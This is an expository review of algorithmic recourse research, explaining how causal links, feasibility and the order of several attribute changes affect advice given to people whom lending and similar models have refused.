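# Algorithmic recourse with several changes: their order, their feasibility and the causal links between them

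## Algorithmic recourse and recommendations that combine several changes

Algorithmic recourse consists of the actions a person can take to turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one. Lenders, employers, insurers and public agencies use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a policy or a benefit. Machine learning researchers have developed methods to work out what would have to change for a rejected person to get a favourable decision from the model. Often several things would have to change together, which requires extra thought because one change may cause or hinder another.

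A recommendation that gives only target values for several features does not tell a person where to start or how one change will affect the others. For example, a bank whose model has refused a loan might advise the applicant to raise their job skill, income and savings. The applicant could start by enrolling on a course, asking their employer for a raise, or setting up a monthly transfer into a savings account. The course may lead to a better-paid job, and that job to savings, in which case the course is the only step the applicant has to take deliberately. But the course may also cost money, so that savings fall before they rise.

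A person's attributes are the facts about them that the model uses, such as income (many papers say "features"). A recourse set is the set of attribute changes in one recommendation. Here the recourse set contains three changes.

### From explanation to advice

Research on algorithmic recourse began with work on explaining automated decisions. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) sought a way to explain these decisions under European data protection law without requiring anyone to disclose or understand the model's inner workings. They proposed the counterfactual explanation, which describes a set of attributes, close to the person's own, that the model would accept. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have offered it if the applicant earned £45,000. Such a statement could help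 people understand a decision, contest it, or see what to change next time.

Wachter and colleagues' definition includes the condition that "all other variables had remained constant", and they acknowledged that this naively assumes attributes are independent of one another. They accepted the assumption partly because someone checking a file for mistakes can sensibly treat each entry separately, since an error in the recorded income does not alter the recorded age. They also thought it extremely difficult to build an accurate model of how attributes affect each other and explain it to a lay audience. This reasoning works well for checking a file but less well for advice, because a person who actually raises their income will seldom keep everything else constant.

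*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as a person's ability to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model, and it excludes changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger or losing a doctorate. Its method produces a "flipset", a list of alternative sets of changes, each of which would flip the decision. In a flipset for a man in a German credit dataset, one item combines six changes: cutting the loan from $15,857 to $7,968, shortening it from 36 months to 32, bringing his checking account to at least 200, dropping his co-applicant, finding a guarantor, and finding a job. A job would plausibly help with the account balance, and perhaps with the guarantor too. The item lists the job last, but the order of the changes has no meaning.

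*A Survey of Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2022) tabulates more than fifty papers. It separates two questions a refused loan applicant may have: what profile would have led to the loan, and what actions would have led to that profile. Most of the work it reviews addresses only the first question.

### The standard problem

Ustun and colleagues expressed the search for a recommendation as an optimisation problem. In the notation that later papers tend to use, it reads:

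minimise cost(*a*; *x*) over all *a* in *A*(*x*), subject to *h*(*x* + *a*) = +1

Here *x* is the list of the person's attribute values today, and *a* lists the change to each attribute, with a zero wherever the person changes nothing. The non-zero entries of *a* are the recourse set. The entry-by-entry sum *x* + *a* is the profile after the changes. The model *h* returns +1 for approval and −1 for refusal. *A*(*x*) contains the changes open to this person, and cost(*a*; *x*) is the recourse cost, a number for the effort a recommendation demands.

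A recommendation is valid if the model gives the favourable decision once the person has followed it. The reachable set contains every profile that the person can attain through permitted actions, which in this formula means every *x* + *a* with *a* in *A*(*x*). If none of these profiles would receive the favourable decision, the person has no recourse. Ustun and colleagues can prove when a person has no recourse under a linear model, which scores people by a weighted sum of their attributes.

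To audit a model, Ustun and colleagues measure each change by how many percentiles of the population the person would have to move up or down, and take the largest as the cost. A cost of 0.25 means that the person must move at least one attribute by 25 percentiles. On this measure, five changes of 25 percentiles have the same cost as one. To build flipsets, they instead add up a term for each attribute, so every extra change raises the total. But the term for income is the same whether or not the person has just acquired a skill that employers pay for.

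The formula describes a profile before and after the changes, but not how long they take. It also ignores their order, because addition gives the same result in any sequence. Three changes can be made in 6 orders and six changes in 720, but every order of the same changes gives the same *x* + *a* and the same cost. The formula doesn't link attributes either, so increasing the entry for income leaves the entry for savings unchanged. The solution therefore specifies only the profile to reach. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, compares it to telling a mountaineer which refuge is nearest in a straight line. With a topographic map, one could recommend the quickest route, which might lead to a different refuge.

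Researchers have since added requirements to the formula. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) gives the usual list: besides validity and minimum cost, a recommendation should be feasible, meaning that the person can realistically carry it out, and plausible, meaning that the resulting profile might occur in the population. These requirements rule out some unsuitable profiles, but a recommendation can satisfy all of them without telling the applicant which change to make first.

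Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, identified two assumptions behind treating a target profile as a plan of action. The first is that the difference between a person's current profile and the target translates directly into a set of actions. The second is that a more distant profile always takes more effort to reach. The first holds only if changing one attribute doesn't affect others, or if the person holds every other attribute fixed. Holding them fixed may itself take a lot of effort or be impossible, in which case the second assumption fails as well.

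*Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an example of how far off the standard advice can be. A lender approves anyone whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1 unit. An applicant has an income of 1 and spending of 0.5, so the gap is 0.5 too small, and solving the standard recourse problem gives the advice to earn 0.5 more. But people who earn more tend to spend more. If each extra unit of income brings α extra units of spending, the applicant's income must rise by 1/(2(1 − α)). With α at 0.5, that is 1, twice the recommended rise. With α at 1 or above, no rise is enough. The error arises even with the simplest possible causal link and only one recommended change, so it doesn't depend on the order of changes.

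### Causal graphs and interventions

Researchers represent such links with a causal graph, a diagram without loops in which arrows run from each attribute to those it directly affects. For the loan applicant, the graph might have an arrow from job skill to income and another from income to savings. The graph shows which attributes affect which, but not by how much.

A structural causal model supplies the amounts. It adds to the graph an equation for each attribute, which gives the attribute's value from its causes and from unobserved factors. In an example from Karimi and colleagues in the 2020 paper, people put aside 30% of their salary, so that

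bank balance = 0.3 × salary + *U*

where *U* stands for everything else that affects the balance, such as an inheritance or an expensive hobby. The full model also includes a probability distribution for the unobserved factors. As Plečko and colleagues point out, analysts almost never get to observe either the equations or that distribution. They have to assume or estimate them, and any advice that relies on the model inherits the error.

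In such a model, an action is an intervention, which changes one of the equations. A hard intervention fixes an attribute at a value regardless of its causes. In the 2020 paper's example, air gets colder with altitude, but a farmer who builds a climate-controlled greenhouse sets the temperature inside, so moving the farm uphill no longer affects it. An additive, or soft, intervention adds an amount to an attribute while its causes keep acting on it. For example, depositing money borrowed from family is an additive intervention on the bank balance of someone who continues to save 30% of their salary.

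The distinction between additive and hard interventions matters once a recommendation combines two changes. Suppose the borrower adds $5,000 to the account and also gets a raise of $10,000. If the deposit is an additive intervention, the balance goes up by $8,000, because the borrower saves $3,000 of the raise. If it is a hard intervention that fixes the balance at $5,000 above its old level, the raise adds nothing to the balance. The right description depends on the action, not on the mathematics. For example, a patient who injects insulin cannot switch off the body's own regulation of it, so only the additive description makes sense.

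Given a causal graph, recourse methods can search over interventions and follow their effects through the graph. This accounts for the causal links between changes but does not give their order. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that uses a matrix to carry each recommended addition to everything downstream of it, so the calculation fully accounts for knock-on effects. The resulting recommendation is still a single list of amounts with no sequence.

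### Four questions about order

The order of the changes might affect a person's final situation, the effort required, whether a given step is possible, and the chance of success along the way. For the same person, it can affect some of these and not others.

In one fairly clear case, the order of the changes makes no difference to the end point. Beretta shows that if the equations are linear and the interventions additive, the total effect of several interventions is the sum of their separate effects, which is the same in any order. When the relationships are nonlinear, the total effect is generally no longer that sum. But the same additions still enter the same equations, so a model that describes only the final, settled state gives one answer for every order.

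The order of actions can still matter because of how people specify them. In *Ordered Counterfactual Explanation by Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization*, Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2020) constructed a loan dataset in which one extra point of job skill raises income by 6. Suppose the applicant can also sign a contract that fixes income at 6 above its current level. If the applicant gains the skill first, income rises by 6 and the contract then fixes it at 12 above the starting level. If the applicant signs first, the contract fixes income at 6 above the starting level and the new skill adds nothing. The contract is worded the same way in both cases, but the "current level" is 6 higher when the applicant gains the skill first.

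The order in which an applicant makes changes can affect the total effort even when it doesn't affect the final profile. Suppose the recommendation is to raise skill by 1 and income by 6. An applicant who raises skill first gains the income as a result and has nothing left to do. One who starts with income has to find all 6 some other way, perhaps by working longer hours, and still has to acquire the skill. Both reach the same profile because Kanamori and colleagues assume that an attribute, once changed, stays where it is during later steps. Their method searches for the ordered action that takes the least effort, where an ordered action is a set of changes together with the sequence in which to make them.

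Some sequences of actions are impossible. The 2020 paper by Karimi and colleagues gives the example of a patient who may have heart surgery only after medication has brought their blood pressure under control. Normal blood pressure is here a precondition, a requirement that must hold before someone can take an action. For the loan applicant, the better-paid job may require a certificate that only the course provides. Preconditions should not be treated as a matter of effort, because a method that only assigns the wrong order a high cost will still recommend it when the alternatives score worse.

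The chance of success on the way is perhaps the least clear-cut of the four, because it depends on what happens between the advice and the next decision. *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) uses the term "iterative partial fulfillment" for cases in which someone carries out only part of a suggested action and then needs fresh advice. Ustun and colleagues warn that even someone who makes every change in a flipset may fail if they unknowingly alter an attribute it does not show. The invalidation rate measures one part of this risk, the probability that recourse fails when a person carries out its steps inexactly.

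Circumstances can also change through no fault of the person. Plečko and colleagues describe a student who fails an exam, follows advice to attend office hours, and retakes the exam two weeks later. The student's ability is probably much the same at the second attempt, but their sleep and stress may differ, so the advice can raise the chance of passing without guaranteeing it.

The order of the changes matters because it determines the applicant's position if the plan is interrupted. Suppose the sequence that takes the least effort begins with the course, and the applicant pays the fees out of savings but then has to drop out. The next application will show the same skill and income as the one the bank refused, but a smaller bank balance. If the applicant had begun with the raise, an interruption at the same point might have left a stronger application, even though the whole plan would have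 taken more effort.

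## How a change in one attribute alters others

Karimi and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on interventions, worked through a loan example in which comparing an applicant's profile with a nearby acceptable one gives poor advice. The applicant earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves anyone for whom

salary + 5 × bank balance ≥ $225,000

The applicant's total is $200,000, which is $25,000 too low. If salary and balance were unrelated, the applicant could close the gap by increasing the salary by 33%, to $100,000, or the balance by 20%, to $30,000. A standard method recommends adding $5,000 to the balance, which is the smaller change relative to each attribute's range.

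Now suppose that people save 30% of their salary. Each extra dollar of salary adds one dollar to the total directly and another 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 dollars through the balance. A raise of $10,000 is therefore enough, because it takes the salary to $85,000 and the balance to $28,000, for a total of exactly $225,000. By the paper's measure, the raise takes about half as much effort as the $5,000 deposit. But because the raise changes both attributes, it leads to a profile further from the starting point, and a search for the nearest acceptable profile misses it.

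The equation gives the balance after the savings have built up. An applicant who reapplied the day after the raise would have a total of only $210,000. Only causal models that include time can represent this delay.

Ignoring causal links can also produce advice that fails. In the paper's farming example, a team might be told that its rice would yield more at a higher altitude, but the colder air there may cancel the benefit.

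Karimi and colleagues proved that, in general, the listed changes lead to the target profile only if they affect nothing outside the list. For example, to raise their salary and keep their balance at $25,000, the applicant would have to spend the money they would normally save. A method could avoid this problem by recommending changes only to attributes that affect nothing else, but that would limit the applicant to changing their bank balance and rule out advice to look for a better-paid job.

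### Recourse through minimal interventions

Karimi and colleagues proposed to search over interventions instead of profiles:

minimise cost(*A*; *x*) over all feasible sets of interventions *A*, subject to *h*(*x*<sub>*A*</sub>) = +1

Here *x*<sub>*A*</sub> is the profile the person would have after carrying out *A*, including the changes that *A* causes in other attributes. The cost covers only what the person does deliberately, so savings that result from a raise add nothing to it. This approach is called recourse through minimal interventions.

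They compute *x*<sub>*A*</sub> with a three-step procedure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl: abduction, action and prediction. Abduction infers the person's unobserved factors from their present attributes. The applicant's salary accounts for 0.3 × $75,000 = $22,500 of the $25,000 balance, so unobserved factors must account for the other $2,500. Action replaces the equations for the attributes the person intervenes on, here by setting the salary to $85,000. Prediction then recalculates the attributes that depend on those, keeping the unobserved factors the same, which gives a balance of 0.3 × $85,000 + $2,500 = $28,000.

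When unobserved factors simply add to each equation, the procedure reduces to one line per attribute. Let *f* stand for the part of an attribute's value that comes from its causes:

- With no intervention, new value = old value + *f*(new causes) − *f*(old causes).
- With a hard intervention, new value = old value + chosen change.
- With an additive intervention, new value = old value + chosen change + *f*(new causes) − *f*(old causes).

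If the causal model is correct, the set of interventions that requires the least effort never requires more than a feasible plan derived from a counterfactual explanation, because that plan is itself one of the candidates. Karimi and colleagues estimated the difference using four attributes from the German credit dataset: gender, age, loan amount and repayment period. One 32-year-old man had asked for $1,938 over 24 months. Under the standard method, the advice was in effect to wait six years. Under the search over interventions, it was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, and the causal model predicted that the repayment period would then shorten to 22 months without further action. By the paper's measure, this required 42% less effort. Across 50 people with unfavourable predictions, the standard advice required on average 39% more effort when the lender's model was a logistic regression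 and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

The researchers calculated these percentages within a causal model that they had fitted themselves using linear regression. The percentages show how much effort people would save if that model were right, but nobody in the experiment followed the advice.

People cannot set their own credit score directly, but it changes when their salary or savings change. A method that treats attributes as independent has to hold fixed any attribute that the person cannot change directly. A causal model lets the method leave the credit score off the list of actions and still count any improvement in it that the actions cause.

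The paper pairs each action with one attribute, but a real action may change several. Taking a better-paid job, for instance, changes both a person's income and their length of employment. The paper leaves this difficulty for later work.

### When the order changes the end point

The minimal-intervention problem returns a set of interventions without an order. Whether their order affects the final profile depends on what happens to an attribute after the person has changed it. The derivation below, which does not come from a published paper, applies the rules for interventions to the numbers in Kanamori and colleagues' loan dataset, where one extra point of job skill raises income by 6. The recourse set consists of raising skill by 1 and raising income by 6.

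Suppose first that both interventions are hard, with targets set at the outset. Income then ends 6 above its original level in either order. If the applicant changes skill first, income rises by 6 as a result, and the second intervention fixes it at that level. If the applicant fixes income first, the later change in skill no longer affects it.

If both interventions are additive, the skill raises income by 6 and the applicant's own effort raises it by another 6, for a total of 12 in either order.

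The order matters if the applicant brings income to its target once and then leaves it free to respond to other changes. If the applicant changes skill first, income rises by 6, which already meets its target. If the applicant changes income first, it rises by 6 to the target, and the change in skill then adds another 6, so income ends 12 higher. The gap between the two orders equals the effect of skill on income, so it would disappear without that effect.

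The contract in the earlier example gives the opposite pattern. It sets income at 6 above its level at signing, so the target depends on the signing date, and income stays at that target afterwards.

| What the applicant does to income | Rise if skill comes first | Rise if income comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes it at 6 above the original level and holds it there (hard) | 6 | 6 |
| Adds 6 to whatever it is (additive) | 12 | 12 |
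| Brings it to 6 above the original level once, without holding it | 6 | 12 |
| Fixes it at 6 above the level on the day and holds it there | 12 | 6 |

Most actions a loan applicant can take are probably additive. Extra shifts, for example, raise a person's pay without stopping a new qualification from raising it further. Hard interventions on income are rarer because few people can keep their income fixed whatever else changes, and a salary agreement does so only until the next negotiation.

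But advice often names a target, and an applicant who stops on reaching it has made a set-once change. Suppose a lender tells someone to clear their credit card and take a course, and they put the $2,000 course fee on the card. They end with no debt if they take the course first, but owe $2,000 if they clear the card first. Taking the course first also means paying off $2,000 more, so the two orders differ in effort as well as in result.

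Order can also matter because pay rises are often percentages. If someone earning 50 gets a 10% raise, their income goes to 55, and the new skill then adds 6 to make it 61. If they gain the skill first, the raise applies to 56 and takes their income to 61.6. The raise adds 5 in the first case and 5.6 in the second, so it is no longer a fixed additive intervention.

An additive recommendation also needs smaller amounts than a list of target values. If the lender requires income to rise by only 6, a method that accounts for the link would recommend the skill alone. Someone who treats the two target values as separate tasks and completes both may do twice as much as the lender requires.

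### A cost for combinations, without a sequence

Avasarala and colleagues use additive interventions throughout, so their model falls in the second row of the table. A matrix carries each addition to the downstream attributes, summing the effects along every path in the causal graph. In the data-generating equations of their loan example, one unit of education adds 0.5 to income, and one unit of income adds 1.5 to savings. One unit of education therefore adds 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 to savings.

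Their cost function is quadratic. For two changes of sizes *a*₁ and *a*₂, it has the form

cost = *c*₁₁*a*₁² + 2*c*₁₂*a*₁*a*₂ + *c*₂₂*a*₂²

The middle term can represent changes that are easier or harder to make together. If *c*₁₂ is negative, the cost of making two increases together is less than the sum of their separate costs, as it might be for someone whose new employer also pays for training. If it is positive, the combined cost is higher, perhaps because both changes take up the same evenings. The formula contains only the amounts of the changes, so it gives the same cost whichever comes first. Kanamori and colleagues' method instead uses a matrix of interactions between attributes to calculate a cost for each possible order.

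The quadratic form leads to a simple solution. Avasarala and colleagues assume that each person gets the recommendation that raises their score the most, net of cost. It works out as

*a*\* = (κ/2) *C*⁻¹*G**w*

where *w* holds the model's weights, *G* is the matrix of total effects, *C* holds the cost coefficients, and κ is larger when people can change more easily. Suppose the lender's score depends only on income, one unit of skill adds 6 to income, and a unit of either change costs the same. The formula then recommends six times as much extra skill as extra income, because the skill does most of the work indirectly. The person's own attributes do not appear in the formula, so everyone gets the same amounts.

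The paper is mainly about what happens to the lender. If many refused people follow the advice, the next group of applicants will look different, and the lender will have to retrain its model. Some changes, such as opening dummy credit card accounts, raise a person's score without making them any better at repaying loans. Avasarala and colleagues therefore look for a stable model, one that retraining on the changed population would reproduce.

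They tested two training procedures on a partly simulated loan dataset with seven attributes and on records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. The first, which fully retrains the model in each round, settled quickly on the Taiwan data at every strength of response tested. On the loan data, it settled when people responded weakly but not when κ, the strength of response, was 5, 10 or 15. The second, which adjusts the model a little in each round, made steady progress on both datasets. The proven guarantee covers only values of κ up to about 10⁻⁸, so the evidence that the procedures work at realistic strengths comes from the experiments. Models that allowed for people's responses also did better than an ordinary model that ignored them, and the advantage grew as the responses became stronger.

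In another experiment, which bears more directly on joint changes, the researchers kept the causal graph fixed and varied how much effort each change took. The recommendations concentrated near the start of the causal chain when changes there took little effort, and moved towards the end when changes there did. In one version, the researchers made it impossible to act directly on savings in the loan data or on the credit limit in the Taiwan data. Both still changed substantially, because changes to other attributes affected them. The attributes that change can therefore be quite different from the ones a person has to act on.

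In all of these cost profiles, the researchers set a cost for each attribute separately, with no cross terms. The experiments therefore did not test the part of the cost function that covers combinations of changes. The researchers also simulated how people respond, using a causal graph they had assumed.

### When the causal model is uncertain

Lenders rarely know the true causal model. Karimi and colleagues called this the main limitation of their approach, and noted that work on causal fairness criteria has the same problem. They replied that it affects any method that recommends real actions, because a method with no causal graph still makes the causal assumption that attributes are independent or that people can hold them fixed without effort. This is a good answer to critics who would rather leave causality out, but it gives a lender no reason to trust any particular graph.

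More data may not settle the matter. Plečko and colleagues give an example that can be read as a course affecting a test score. In one version, everyone who takes the course scores 1 point more than they would have without it. In the other, someone who would have scored *U* without the course scores 1 − *U* with it. If *U* follows a bell curve centred on zero, the two versions produce the same distribution of scores among people who take the course, and also among those who do not, so a randomised trial that tests each person once could not tell the versions apart. But for someone who scored 0.5 without the course and needs 1 to pass, the first version predicts a score of 1.5 with the course and the second predicts 0.5 again.

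*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proved that if the changed attributes affect others, nobody can in general guarantee recourse without the true equations, regardless of how much data they have or of what type. The paper therefore replaced the guarantee with a probability and offered two ways to estimate it.

One way is to consider every smooth equation that might link an attribute to its causes, and weight each by how well it fits the data. The result is a range of possible outcomes for each action. The method then requires

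average predicted score ≥ 0.5 + γ × standard deviation of the score

where 0.5 is the approval threshold and a larger γ gives more cautious advice. This handles uncertainty about the shape of the equations, but it assumes that unobserved factors simply add to each equation and follow a bell curve.

The alternative drops that assumption and estimates a course's effect on an applicant from the average among people who share the attributes that the course cannot affect, such as age. It does not use the applicant's present income to infer their unobserved circumstances, so two people of the same age with very different incomes may get the same prediction for their income after the course. In tests on synthetic and partly synthetic loan data, both approaches gave more reliable recommendations than methods that commit to a single estimated equation, which often recommended actions that failed or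 required larger changes than necessary. Both approaches still need the correct causal graph and assume that no unrecorded factor influences two attributes at once.

#### Several possible graphs

The causal graph may be uncertain, because several graphs can fit the same data equally well. In *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) give the example of a mortgage applicant with savings and debt. Savings may help to reduce debt, or debt may prevent saving. The data fit both explanations, but the action that takes the least effort under each graph fails under the other. An action that sets both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but works under either graph.

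The joint action works because the interventions are hard, meaning that the applicant holds both attributes at their new values. Neither attribute can then affect the other, so the direction of the arrow no longer matters. This does not apply to an applicant who pays off a debt once and lets it build up again. In that case, the better order would also depend on which graph is correct, since the applicant should change the affected attribute last.

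Li and colleagues developed one method that looks for an action that works under every candidate causal graph, and another that accepts an action if it works under a chosen share of them. The first method may find no action. Suppose a person can change only one attribute, the lender's model depends on another, and the data cannot show which of the two causes the other. No action works in the graphs where the second attribute causes the first. In an example with 20 candidate graphs, the second method found an action for all 100 people when the action had to work under 60% of the graphs, for 95 people at 80%, and for 38 at 90%.

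In a test with 1,000 simulated people, relaxing the demand for full agreement raised the number who received a recommendation from 341 to 436, but the number whose recommendation worked fell from 251 to 184. The success rate among those who received one therefore dropped from about 74% to 42%. The number of successes probably fell because the relaxed search also gave easier but less reliable actions to people for whom a more reliable one existed.

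Even the strict version failed for about a quarter of the people who received its recommendations, because agreement between graphs does not remove errors in the estimated equations. The approach also assumes a known set of possible graphs that includes the true one.

#### Doing without a graph

Pawelczyk, Tiyavorabun and Kasneci (2022), in *Decomposing Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decision Making*, tried to capture the links between attributes without a causal graph. They point out that someone can raise their income through a promotion or by moving to another company. A promotion lets their time in the job keep growing, but a move resets it, and the model could then reject them despite the higher income.

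The DEAR method starts with an attribute that the person might change directly. It trains a neural network to compress the rest of the person's profile into a code that is independent of this attribute, and to rebuild the full profile from the code and the attribute. It then changes the attribute, keeps the code fixed, and uses the network to fill in the other attributes. The deliberate change is called a direct action, and the accompanying changes are called indirect actions. Unlike the minimal-intervention approach, DEAR includes both in the cost, so an applicant's extra savings count as effort even when they follow from a raise.

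Pawelczyk and colleagues compared DEAR with five other methods on datasets about income, reoffending and credit, using two types of prediction model for each. DEAR found a profile with the desired prediction for every person in all six combinations, and its median cost was up to about 50% lower than that of methods that search among realistic profiles. These success rates only measure whether the model gives the desired prediction for the profile the network built. A person who made the direct change might not end up with that profile, and Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that DEAR's results "should not be mistaken for causal recourses".

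In the population that Karimi and colleagues simulated for the salary example, people with an extra $1,000 in the bank earn on average about $3,100 more, because high earners save more. A simple linear method that relies on such patterns would calculate that a deposit of about $3,080 is enough for approval, because it would predict that the salary would rise by $9,600 as well. But a deposit does not raise anyone's salary, so the applicant would still be $9,600 short. If the method had started from salary, the same pattern would have given roughly the right answer. DEAR does not need a graph, but its output is sound advice only if the chosen attribute causes the accompanying changes.

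### Learning from people who followed the advice

The methods described so far either assume that a person's unobserved circumstances stay the same from one decision to the next or average over other people. Plečko and colleagues divide these circumstances into a fixed part and a part that can change. In their exam example, the student's ability is fixed, while sleep and stress can change. Attending office hours adds 1 to the score, and the pass mark is 1. If nothing else changed, a student who scored 0 without attending would score exactly 1 by attending, and would pass. When sleep and stress take new values, the chance of passing is only one half.

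To predict such chances from ordinary data, Plečko and colleagues assume post-recourse stability, which means that the fixed part of a person's circumstances carries over and the variable part follows the same distribution as before. The assumption would fail if people did better simply because they had taken a test before, or if following the advice made them more stressed. In one version of the exam example, where students sleep less and feel more stress the second time, the average score after office hours is −1 instead of 1.

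Stability alone does not show how closely a person's second result will follow their first. Someone who saves more than most people on the same salary may or may not continue to do so after a raise. The number τ measures how closely people's rank among others in the same position carries over. At 1 the rank stays the same, and at 0 the earlier rank gives no information about the later one. Ordinary data cannot reveal τ because they contain only one observation of each person, so one suggestion is to calculate the chance of success for a range of τ values.

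They applied this to records of 10,459 applicants for home equity credit. The recommendation was to make two changes together, raising the share of accounts that have never been overdue to 85% and cutting the balance on revolving credit to 20% of the limit. As τ fell, the predicted results spread more widely, which changed the estimated probability of approval.

A lender could learn τ by recording the same people before and after they follow its advice. Such records would also help with Karimi and colleagues' impossibility result in the paper on imperfect knowledge, which relies on never seeing the same person under both conditions. Plečko and colleagues reply that when a person's circumstances barely change, their second application comes close to showing them under the other condition. The more those circumstances change between decisions, the less the second application reveals about what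 would have happened at the first.

With before-and-after records, the researchers can also test whether their statistical model of τ fits. In simulations with 5,000 ordinary records and 500 records of people who had followed advice, the test behaved as it should when the model was correct and usually detected an incorrect one. For cases where stability fails, they developed another method that learns to predict the later values directly from the person's earlier values and new circumstances. On 50 simulated test cases, its predictions were closer to the true values than those of methods that assumed stability or ignored the earlier values.

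The before-and-after records in these tests were simulated. Real ones would be harder to use because only refused people have a reason to follow the advice, and some of them will not. The methods can correct for this if the decision to follow the advice depends only on recorded attributes, but unrecorded factors such as motivation or family support might also matter. The methods also require a known causal graph with no unrecorded common causes.

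When a recommendation has several steps, a record of the first and second applications shows where the person started and finished, but not the order in which they made the changes. If some people cleared their debts before taking a course and others did so afterwards, the data would mix the two groups. To learn whether one order works better, a lender would need to record when each person completed each step.

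## Finding the cheapest order of changes

Without such records, researchers have to calculate a recommended order from assumed links between attributes. Kanamori and colleagues calculate how much of a later change an earlier one already brings about, as when a course leads to a pay rise. Naumann and Ntoutsi (2021), in *Consequence-aware Sequential Counterfactual Generation*, calculate how much easier an earlier change makes a later one, as when a degree helps someone get a job they still have to apply for.

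### What each step leaves to do

Kanamori and colleagues' method, Ordered Counterfactual Explanation (OrdCE), represents the causal links with an interaction matrix *M*, which has a row and a column for each attribute. The entry *M*<sub>ij</sub> is how much attribute *j* changes when attribute *i* goes up by one unit. Like the entries in Avasarala and colleagues' matrix, these are total effects. In the loan dataset, one point of education adds one point of job skill and so raises income by 6, although no arrow joins education and income directly.

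If *B* holds the effects along single arrows, then

*M* = *I* + *B* + *B*² + … + *B*<sup>D−1</sup>

where *D* is the number of attributes, *B*² covers paths of two arrows, and so on. The identity matrix *I* stands for each attribute's effect on itself.

Experts can supply these numbers, or an algorithm can estimate them. In their experiments, the researchers used DirectLiNGAM, which infers the direction of each arrow from the shape of the noise in the data. It requires linear relationships and noise that does not follow a bell curve. One of the probabilistic methods of Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues requires noise that does follow a bell curve, so a lender who used both on the same data would be making contradictory assumptions.

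Now number the recommended changes *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃ and so on, in the order in which the applicant makes them. Some of change *k* may already have happened as a result of earlier steps. The amount still needed is

Δ<sub>k</sub> = *a*<sub>k</sub> − (*M*<sub>1k</sub>Δ₁ + *M*<sub>2k</sub>Δ₂ + … + *M*<sub>k−1,k</sub>Δ<sub>k−1</sub>)

The ordering cost adds up these amounts, ignoring their signs:

ordering cost = *s*₁|Δ₁| + *s*₂|Δ₂| + … + *s*<sub>K</sub>|Δ<sub>K</sub>|

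Each *s* puts an attribute on a common scale, for example by dividing by its standard deviation.

One of the paper's examples has a recourse set of three changes: work 1 more hour a day, raise income by 4, and raise health by 3 points. An extra hour adds 4 to income and lowers health by half a point. Income and health do not affect each other.

Suppose the applicant changes hours first, then income, then health. The first step takes 1 unit of effort. It also raises income by the full 4, so the second step needs no effort. But health has dropped by half a point, so the third step needs 3.5 points instead of 3. The ordering cost is *s*<sub>hours</sub> + 3.5*s*<sub>health</sub>.

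If the applicant changes health first, then hours, then income, the steps require changes of 3, 1 and 0. The ordering cost is *s*<sub>hours</sub> + 3*s*<sub>health</sub>, which is lower by half a point of health. Any order that puts income before hours adds 4*s*<sub>income</sub>, because the applicant has to find income that the longer hours would have brought. Of the six possible orders, only health, hours, income avoids both extra costs.

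By this formula, an applicant should change a cause before its effect if the link helps, and after it if the link harms.

### When a later step undoes an earlier one

The saving of half a point depends on Kanamori and colleagues' assumption that later steps don't affect an attribute that has already been changed. In the order with this saving, the applicant gains 3 points of health and then starts working longer hours. If longer hours still harm health, the applicant ends at +2.5, and the lender may refuse the loan again, since approval in this dataset depends on income and health. To end at +3, the applicant would first have to gain 3.5 points, as in the other order.

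If every link stays active throughout, the applicant has to add 1 hour and 3.5 points of health directly, and nothing to income, whatever the order of the changes. The total effort needed to reach the target is therefore the same in all six orders. This follows from Beretta's result that the effects of additive interventions in a linear model add up.

As with set-once changes, order matters to someone who works through the list without doing these calculations. An applicant overshoots the target by starting with income and falls short by starting with health. Changing causes first, and then bringing each affected attribute to its target, avoids both mistakes whether the link helps or harms. OrdCE recommends the same order for helpful links but the reverse for harmful ones.

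Whether the assumption holds depends on the attribute. A certificate stays valid however many hours its holder works, but a person's fitness may decline if they work longer days. Among recent papers, *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) uses additive interventions by default, while Li and colleagues use hard ones.

The OrdCE formula is also not fully consistent with its own assumption. Suppose the applicant is to raise job skill by 1, then education by 1, then income by 12. The formula attributes 6 of the income increase to skill and 6 to education, so the applicant need not raise income any further. But education raises income only through skill in this dataset, and the formula assumes that skill no longer moves once the applicant has changed it. Education would then add nothing, and the applicant would be 6 short. The problem arises because *M* contains total effects, including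 those that pass through attributes the applicant has already changed. It affects only sequences in which the applicant changes an intermediate attribute before its cause.

### Choosing the changes and the order together

A simple approach would be to choose the changes first and then put them in the best order. OrdCE instead chooses both at once:

minimise distance cost(*a*) + γ × ordering cost(*a*, order), subject to *h*(*x* + *a*) = +1

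The distance cost is an ordinary recourse cost that ignores order, such as one based on percentiles. The number γ sets how much weight the order gets.

The joint search can prefer a longer list. Suppose an applicant needs 6 more income, and one point of skill would bring it. Writing *c* for the distance cost of each change, the two options cost:

- income alone: *c*<sub>income</sub> + 6γ*s*<sub>income</sub>
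- skill, then income: *c*<sub>skill</sub> + *c*<sub>income</sub> + γ*s*<sub>skill</sub>

The second option is cheaper if γ is greater than *c*<sub>skill</sub>/(6*s*<sub>income</sub> − *s*<sub>skill</sub>), provided the denominator is positive. With a lower γ, OrdCE returns a plan in which the applicant finds the income some other way.

Both totals include the distance cost of the income change, so the second option's total counts income that the skill brings by itself. The income change also has to stay on the list, because the approval condition tests *x* + *a*, which leaves out knock-on effects. Karimi and colleagues' search over interventions could return the skill alone.

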